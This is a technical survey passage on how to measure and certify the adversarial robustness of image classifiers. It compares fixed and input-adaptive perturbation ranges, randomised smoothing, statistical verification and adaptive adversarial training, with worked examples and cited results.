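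These boxes are more useful for understanding a network than for scoring it. An engineer can use them to see which inputs the network tolerates changes to, and whether it reacts differently to brighter and darker pixels. But two networks will have boxes of different shapes, and a wider box isn't better if the extra width is in directions that no real perturbation takes.

### Guarantees beyond one input

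A robustness proof for one test image doesn't cover other images. A verifier can instead prove a property for every possible input above a certain level of confidence. For example, VHAGaR computes the minimal globally robust bound, which is the smallest score gap at which a given perturbation can't change the label of any input.

For the linear classifier, an ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε can lower the score by at most (3 + 4)ε. At ε = 0.1, this bound is 0.7, so every input with a larger score gap is safe, including inputs nobody has tested. The input (1, 1) has a gap of 2.5, well above the bound.

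In a deep network, the same question covers every combination of pixel values, most of which don't look like anything. A single steep region among these can raise the bound so high that few real images exceed it. This method removes the need to choose test inputs, but the evaluator must still specify the perturbation, including ε.

Some safety properties are defined without a perturbation range. Ladner and colleagues include a benchmark in which a controller must meet safety conditions everywhere in its operating space, for systems with two to six state variables. The limits on the inputs come from the states the machine can be in. This is probably the best justified kind of range, but it suits systems with a few measurable inputs and has no obvious equivalent for photographs.

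### Certified radii from random noise

Randomised smoothing can guarantee robustness for networks too large for a complete verifier. The certified ℓ2 radius around an input, explained in the section on robustness curves, is R = σΦ⁻¹(p), where σ is the noise level and p is the probability that the network predicts the correct label when noise is added to the input.

The formula inverts the linear classifier's flip probability. With a flat boundary at distance d, the probability of the correct label is p = Φ(d/σ), so d = σΦ⁻¹(p). A flat boundary is the worst case because, for a given p, no other arrangement of correct and incorrect inputs allows a shorter perturbation to reduce the probability to one half. The guarantee therefore holds for any network, and the method needs only the labels it outputs.

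However, the noise level limits the radius. The evaluator replaces p with a lower bound that holds with, say, 99.9% confidence. If all n noisy copies receive the correct label, that bound is 0.001^(1/n). With 100,000 copies, the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ, even if the network never makes a mistake.

| Noise level σ | Largest possible radius with 100,000 copies |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 |
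| 1 | 3.8 |

Certifying large radii requires a large noise level σ, which makes the images harder to classify and usually lowers accuracy. The evaluator has to choose σ before testing or use a method that varies it by input, and this choice has much the same role as the choice of ε in other evaluations. The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, which has to process many noisy copies of each input, not to the original network alone.

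Averaging these radii over the test inputs brings back the problem that Sun and colleagues found with uncapped averages.

### Proofs that allow rare failures

Statistical verification tests whether the probability of failure inside a region is below a tolerated level. If n independent random perturbations cause no failure, an evaluator can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n, or 0.03% for ten thousand perturbations. This limit doesn't depend on the size of the network or the number of inputs, so statistical methods work where complete verifiers run out of time. NNV, one of the tools in VNN-COMP 2026, uses a related statistical method for this reason, but Ladner and colleagues note that it gives only probabilistic guarantees.

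A drawback is that the evaluator must choose a distribution as well as a range. Suppose we test the linear classifier at the input (1, 1) with an ℓ∞ range of 0.4. A verifier finds a counterexample, because lowering both inputs by 0.4 reduces the score by 2.8, which flips the label. If the perturbations are spread evenly over the square, only about 0.6% of them flip the label. If each input moves by exactly 0.4, up or down with equal probability, 25% of the perturbations flip it. An evaluator who tolerates a failure rate of 1% would accept the classifier under the first distribution and reject it under the second, although the range is the same.

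An engineer can measure the distribution of sensor noise, so a statistical guarantee may be what the application needs. But no distribution is right for an attacker, who chooses the perturbation. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network in Pu and colleagues' experiment did well in random noise but failed on every image under attack. A statistical test could give that network a fairly good result with high confidence, and the result would be correct for that kind of noise.

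## Fitting the range to each input

An evaluator who has estimated how far each input lies from a decision boundary can use those distances to set the ranges. Instead of one ε for the whole test set, each input x gets an adaptive range

ε(x) = c · b(x),

where b(x) is the distance from x to a boundary and c is a constant that the evaluator chooses. An attack, random noise or a verifier then tests each input within its own range, and the score is the share of inputs that pass.

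The formula doesn't specify which boundary to use. It could be the boundary of the network under test, the boundary of another network, or the true border between the classes, which an evaluator has to estimate from labelled data. If the boundary belongs to the network under test, the score can stop measuring robustness.

### The argument for unequal ranges

Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, argue that the usual perturbation size of 8/255 is too large for some CIFAR-10 images and too small for others. In their example, a perturbation of that size can turn a picture of a bird into a picture of a deer, while one picture of a deer keeps its class under much larger changes.

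This seems to contradict Yang and colleagues, who found that balls around CIFAR-10 training images of different classes don't overlap until their radius reaches 27/255. But they measured distances between images in the data set, and the deer near the bird are not in the training set. Bartoldson and colleagues also found, in their human study, that some images no longer match their label at 8/255. So Balaji and colleagues are probably right that 8/255 is too large for some images, though it isn't clear how many.

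*On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (Chowdhury and Urner, 2021) gives an example with four inputs in a plane. Two are on the left, at heights 0.9 and 1.1, and two are on the right, at heights 0.9 and 2. Each pair has different labels. A straight boundary at height 1 classifies all four correctly, but it passes needlessly close to the lower input on the right. A better boundary would bend upwards on the right to pass halfway between the two inputs there. The table compares the two boundaries in a worst-case test.

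| Range | Straight boundary | Bent boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 for every input | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 for every input | 25% | 50% |
| Just under half the distance to the nearest input with another label | 75% | 100% |

At a range of 0.09, the two boundaries look equally good. At 0.5, the bent one scores higher but still fails on both left-hand inputs, though no classifier could get both right at that range. When each input has its own range, the test counts only the one avoidable weakness as an error. A robustness curve would also distinguish the two boundaries, but it wouldn't show which failures were avoidable.

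### When the tested network sets its own ranges

Setting b(x) to the tested network's own boundary distance, d(x), causes a problem. The following derivation is our own, not a published result. Suppose the range is c·d(x) and the test is worst-case.

1. A misclassified input has d(x) = 0 and fails at any range.
2. If the network classifies x correctly and c is below 1, every perturbation in the range is smaller than d(x), the smallest one that causes an error. The input passes.
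3. If c is above 1, the range includes that smallest perturbation, and the input fails.

The score therefore equals the network's ordinary accuracy when c is below 1 and zero when c is above 1, whatever the boundary distances are. Any other rule that keeps the range below d(x) also makes the score equal to ordinary accuracy.

Random noise leads to a similar result. For a linear classifier, the flip probability is Φ(−d/σ), so setting σ = c·d gives

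P(flip) = Φ(−d / (c·d)) = Φ(−1/c).

The distance cancels out. Take two linear networks whose boundaries lie 0.1 and 1.0 from an input, and let c be 0.5.

| Noise | Flip probability, d = 0.1 | Flip probability, d = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 for both networks | 42% | 2.3% |
| σ = half the boundary distance | 2.3% | 2.3% |

The second network can withstand perturbations ten times as large, but the adaptive test gives both networks the same score. The difference in robustness appears only in the ranges, which are 0.05 for the first network and 0.5 for the second.

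In practice the evaluator has only an estimate of d(x), and errors in the estimate can make the scores differ again. If an attack works badly on the first network and overestimates its distance by a factor of two, the noise doubles to 0.1 and the flip probability rises to 16%.

Worst-case tests have the same problem. If the same attack sets the range, with c below 1, and runs the test, it will normally find nothing, because the smallest successful perturbation it has found lies outside the range. A stronger attack may succeed, but the score then measures how much the two attacks' results differ. For example, suppose an old attack finds the boundary at a distance of 3.24 and a new one finds it at 1.15. With c = 0.5, the old attack sets the range at 1.62, so the input passes when tested with the old attack and fails with the new one.

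### What remains when the boundary is curved

For a curved boundary, the flip probability is not exactly Φ(−1/c), so the score still measures something. Suppose the boundary has the same curvature κ in every sideways direction, as in the earlier example with 3,072 coordinates. Under the same approximation, the flip probability with σ = c·d is

Φ( −(1 ± s) / c ), where s = κ·d·(n − 1)·c² / 2,

with a plus sign if the boundary curves away from the input and a minus sign if it curves towards it. With c = 0.5 and κ·d = 0.0005, this gives about 0.9% for a boundary that curves away and 5.3% for one that curves towards the input, compared with 2.3% for a flat one.

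The distance appears only in the product κ·d. A network with its boundary at 0.1 and a curvature of 0.005 gets the same score as one with its boundary at 1.0 and a curvature of 0.0005, because the second boundary is the first enlarged ten times. The score measures the shape of the boundary relative to its distance. This can be useful for studying why noise causes more or fewer errors than the nearest boundary point suggests, but it doesn't show how large a perturbation the network withstands.

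### Ways to avoid the circularity

The simplest solution is to report the distances. An evaluator who publishes the adaptive ranges along with the score has already done so, since dividing each range by c gives d(x). Scionis and colleagues take this approach when they search for the smallest successful perturbation. One of their reasons is that a failed attack can look like robustness in a test at a fixed ε, a problem they trace to Carlini and colleagues. Searching for the smallest perturbation doesn't remove that risk, because a weak attack also overestimates distances.

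Another solution is to take the ranges from a reference network and use the same ones for every network under test. Suppose that, in the example above, the reference network's boundary is 0.4 from the input. With c = 0.5, both networks are tested with noise of σ = 0.2. The first flips in 31% of draws and the second in about 3 in 10 million, so the difference is visible again.

The reference network cannot be part of the comparison, because the derivation above would fix its score. The choice of reference also affects the other networks' scores, because an image's critical ε on one network only weakly predicts its critical ε on another, as Bosman and colleagues found.

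An evaluator can also keep one range for all inputs and use the boundary only to decide where to sample. Take a linear classifier with d = 0.5 and noise of σ = 0.1, which flips the label about 3 times in 10 million. Ordinary sampling needs roughly 600 million draws to estimate this probability with a standard error of 8%. A standard technique called importance sampling can do it with about a thousand:

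1. Centre the noise on the nearest boundary point instead of the input, so that about half of the draws flip the label.
2. Give each flip a weight equal to its probability density under the original noise divided by its density under the shifted noise.
3. Average the weights over all draws, counting draws without a flip as zero.

The result is still the flip probability at σ = 0.1, so it stays comparable between networks. A poor estimate of the boundary makes the result less precise but doesn't change what it measures. The main risk for a deep network is that the boundary also comes close to the input in another direction, where the shifted noise rarely produces samples.

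### Choosing a radius from the margin rate

Chowdhury and Urner start with a single range and ask how large it can be. They take the Bayes classifier, which has the highest possible accuracy, and extend it to places without data by using the label of the nearest region that has data. The margin rate M(r) is the share of inputs that lie within r of this classifier's boundary.

Suppose M(0.1) is 1%, and the Bayes classifier's error rate is E. At a range of 0.1, the Bayes classifier fails on the inputs it misclassifies and on at most another 1% near its boundary, so its robust error is at most E + 1%. No classifier can have a robust error below E, so the best possible robust error is between E and E + 1%. A classifier that achieves it has an ordinary error rate of at most E + 1%, so requiring robustness at this range lowers accuracy by at most one percentage point.

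The evaluator can therefore decide how much accuracy they are willing to lose for robustness, then use the largest r whose margin rate stays within that limit. Unlike the smallest distance between classes, the margin rate hardly changes if a few unusual inputs lie very close together.

Chowdhury and Urner also warn that a slightly larger radius can make the most accurate and the most robust classifier disagree on half of all inputs. Take two equally likely inputs with different labels, at 0 and 1 on a line. The margin rate is zero up to r = 0.5 and then jumps to 100%. At r = 0.6, a classifier that gives the same answer everywhere is as robust as any other, since none can be robust at both points. But a classifier with its boundary at 0.7 is equally robust and labels both points correctly. So in this example, the most accurate and the most robust classifier can disagree just above r = 0.5,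 but they don't have to until r exceeds 1, where each ball contains the other point.

The Bayes classifier is unknown for photographs, so nobody can calculate their margin rate directly. An evaluator could estimate the rate from labelled data, but missing images and wrong labels would affect the estimate, as they do for the distance between classes.

### Ranges from the nearest different label

For adaptive ranges, Chowdhury and Urner first define an ideal test. An input passes if the network labels it correctly and keeps that label throughout the largest ball in which the Bayes classifier's label doesn't change. Their practical version replaces this ball with one of radius

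ε(x) = c · ρ(x),

where ρ(x) is the distance from x to the nearest data point with a different label. If c is at most ½, balls around points with different labels can't overlap, because each radius is at most half the distance between the two points. The ranges depend only on the data, so the distance no longer cancels out of the score.

A single labelling error affects fewer images under this rule than under a global range. The SVHN image that appears twice with different labels would reduce the smallest distance between classes to zero for the whole data set. With adaptive ranges, only the two copies get a range of zero. But a mislabelled image in the middle of a class still shrinks the ranges of the correctly labelled images around it.

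For CIFAR-10, choosing c is as hard as choosing ε. With c = ½, the average range is 61/255, which is large enough to make many labels wrong. An average of 8/255 would require a c of about 0.07, and the data give no reason to choose that value. Since random labels give almost the same average distance, the differences between images may also depend more on brightness and texture than on how close an image is to looking like something else.

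Checking a whole ball is difficult, so Chowdhury and Urner suggest labelling random points inside it. This is reasonable with two features, but in thousands of dimensions random points miss most of the errors that an attack finds. They also prove that adding such points to the training data doesn't prevent a nearest-neighbour classifier from becoming accurate, but the number of examples in the proof grows with 3^d·d^(d/2), where d is the number of features. This factor is 18 for two features and more than 10¹⁵⁰⁰ for an MNIST image. Their experiments use artificial data.

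*Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, 2021) independently proposed regions whose shape as well as size depends on the data. The region around an input contains every point that is closer to that input than to any place where the other label is at least as likely. If an input lies at 0 on a line and the other class starts at 3, the input's region extends to 1.5 on the right and without limit on the left.

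They prove that a classifier can be robust throughout all of these regions without losing any accuracy, and that no equally accurate classifier can be robust on larger regions around every input. Accuracy and robustness don't conflict here because the regions are defined to end where a conflict would begin. However, it is strange to require robustness on image regions with no limit on their size. Such regions include noise and grey patterns that are slightly closer to one cat image than to any dog image, and there is no good reason to require a network to call them cats.

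Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri also use smaller regions, whose points must be closer to the input by a factor κ (not the curvature above). With κ = 0.5, the region in the example runs from −3 to 1. They tested two classifiers on artificial data arranged in circles, with 20% of the labels wrong, so the best possible accuracy was 80%. As the training set grew, one classifier approached 80% robust accuracy at κ = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The other had good ordinary accuracy, but its robust accuracy fell as the regions got larger. Each measurement used only three trials of 20 points. The researchers could compute the regions because they had created the data, and they note that nobody can do so in practice.

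### Leaving out the uncertain overlaps

*Black-Box Multi-Robustness Testing for Neural Networks* (Downing and Bultan, 2025) applies the same ℓ2 radius to every input, but uses other inputs to decide which results to ignore. If a perturbed image lies within the radius of two inputs with different labels, the paper's tool, MuL2, treats the image's correct label as uncertain and doesn't report a fault. The overlap is a rough estimate of where the true border between the classes should be. MuL2 ignores these overlaps, so the region in which it reports faults varies from input to input.

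The table shows the faults that MuL2 found in 20 minutes, using 1,000 correctly classified inputs per network.

| Network | Misclassified samples | In an overlap | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1, MNIST | 15,573 | 279 | 1.8% |
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 12,098 | 342 | 2.8% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 5,158 | 184 | 3.6% |

Downing and Bultan chose large radii for this comparison so that many regions would overlap, but the rule still removed fewer than 4% of the faults. One likely reason is that random perturbations in high dimensions rarely reach an overlap, so the rule would probably matter more for an attack.

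A larger radius can also make the test easier. For two inputs with different labels at 0 and 1 on a line, a radius of 0.6 creates an overlap from 0.4 to 0.6. The test excludes this overlap, so between the inputs it covers only the points within 0.4 of either one. At a radius of 0.8 it covers only those within 0.2, and at a radius of 1 it covers none of the space between them. An evaluator who increases the radius to find more faults far from the border therefore stops testing near the border, where faults may be most common.

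The overlaps also depend on the inputs, and using 10,000 instead of 1,000 would create more of them. MuL2 uses only inputs that the network classifies correctly, so two networks could get different overlaps. When Downing and Bultan compared the two MNIST networks at a smaller radius, they avoided this by choosing inputs that both classified correctly. In two hours they found 10,798 faults in LeNet-1 and 554 in LeNet-5. A slower network would also show fewer faults in the same time, but a factor of almost 20 probably reflects a real difference in robustness.

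### Radii that vary during training

Researchers have had more success with adaptive ranges in training than in testing. In *MMA Training*, Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) estimate the smallest perturbation that makes the current network misclassify each training image, then train the network on the image with that perturbation. The radius is therefore the image's distance from the network's own decision boundary. This isn't a problem in training, because the aim is to increase that distance, and the radius grows with it. Once an image's distance reaches a chosen limit, training no longer aims to increase it.

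The table shows their CIFAR-10 results under attack at fixed ℓ∞ ranges.

| Training | No attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed range, 8/255 | 85.1% | 67.7% | 46.5% | 12.3% |
| Fixed range, 16/255 | 68.9% | 58.0% | 46.1% | 22.7% |
| Fixed range, 24/255 | 10.9% | 10.6% | 10.3% | 10.0% |
| Adaptive, limit 12/255 | 88.6% | 68.0% | 43.4% | 11.5% |
| Adaptive, limit 32/255 | 84.4% | 64.8% | 47.2% | 18.9% |

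Training at a fixed 24/255 fails completely, while adaptive training with a limit of 32/255 still gives a useful network, so the adaptive method is much less sensitive to a badly chosen value. But TRADES, which balances accuracy and robustness in a different way, did better at 8/255, reaching 52.9% robust accuracy with about the same ordinary accuracy.

Balaji and colleagues use a simpler rule. If an attack on a training image succeeds, they reduce that image's radius by a small step, and if it fails, they increase it. On CIFAR-10, this raised the ordinary accuracy of one network from 83.2% to 87.3%, while its accuracy under attack at 8/255 fell from 42.4% to 41.2%. They also found that images with small learned radii were often ambiguous and looked like another class after a perturbation of 16/255, while images with large radii kept their appearance. This is encouraging, but it is their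 own impression of selected examples rather than a study with independent observers.

Their ImageNet results show why the test has to use fixed ranges. The adaptively trained network was more accurate than a network trained at 16/255 under attack at 8/255 (54.6% against 49.1%), but less accurate under attack at 16/255 (22.7% against 35.8%). Testing each network within radii fitted to its own boundary would have hidden both differences.

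### Noise that varies by input

In randomised smoothing, a higher noise level σ allows a larger certified radius but lowers accuracy. The usual certificate assumes that the classifier uses the same σ for the original input and for every perturbed version. It therefore doesn't cover classifiers that manage this trade-off by using more noise for inputs far from the boundary and less for inputs close to it, because an attacker who changes the input also changes σ.

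Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, showed that earlier methods of this kind had no valid guarantee. They also calculated how much σ may vary. Suppose a CIFAR-10 image gets the right label in 99.9% of its noisy copies at σ = 0.5. Its certified radius is about 1.5 if σ is constant. If σ varies and drops below 95.3% of its original value anywhere within a distance of 1, this type of proof can't certify even that distance. For ImageNet, the corresponding limit is 99.4%.

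The limits are so strict because noise in many dimensions has an almost constant length. At σ = 0.5, the noise on a CIFAR-10 image is about 27.7 long, with a standard deviation of only 0.35. At σ = 0.45, it is about 24.9 long, almost eight standard deviations shorter. The two kinds of noisy image hardly overlap, so a network could be right on nearly all of one kind and wrong on nearly all of the other.

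One solution is to keep σ constant within a region around each input. *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2020) does this with a memory of earlier inputs. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, object that this makes each result depend on those earlier inputs. They instead use a second smoothed network to choose σ from a short list, and certify that its choice stays the same within some radius. The final guarantee covers the smaller of this radius and the one certified for the label, and its chance of error is the sum of the chances for the two certifications.

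The method takes about 60% more computation than ordinary smoothing. On CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues report relative improvements of 16% to 20% over earlier input-dependent methods at radii between 0.5 and 1. However, *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) repeats the warning about validity when the noise changes with the attacker's perturbation.

The varying σ is part of the classifier rather than the measure, so it doesn't create the circularity described above. The certified radius is still an ordinary ℓ2 length, and the comparisons count how many inputs are certified at the same fixed radii.

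### Few tests as a metric

No one seems to have compared a metric from 2025 or 2026 that gives each input its own range with one that uses a fixed range. The results from training and smoothing can't fill this gap, since both evaluate networks at fixed perturbation sizes.

A useful test would set the adaptive ranges from data or a reference network before anyone looks at the networks to be compared. It would then check whether adaptive scores are better than fixed-range scores at predicting something that matters outside the metric, such as errors on real camera noise or on attacked images whose labels people have confirmed. Both scores would need to use the same amount of computation, and the fixed range would need to be chosen as carefully as c.
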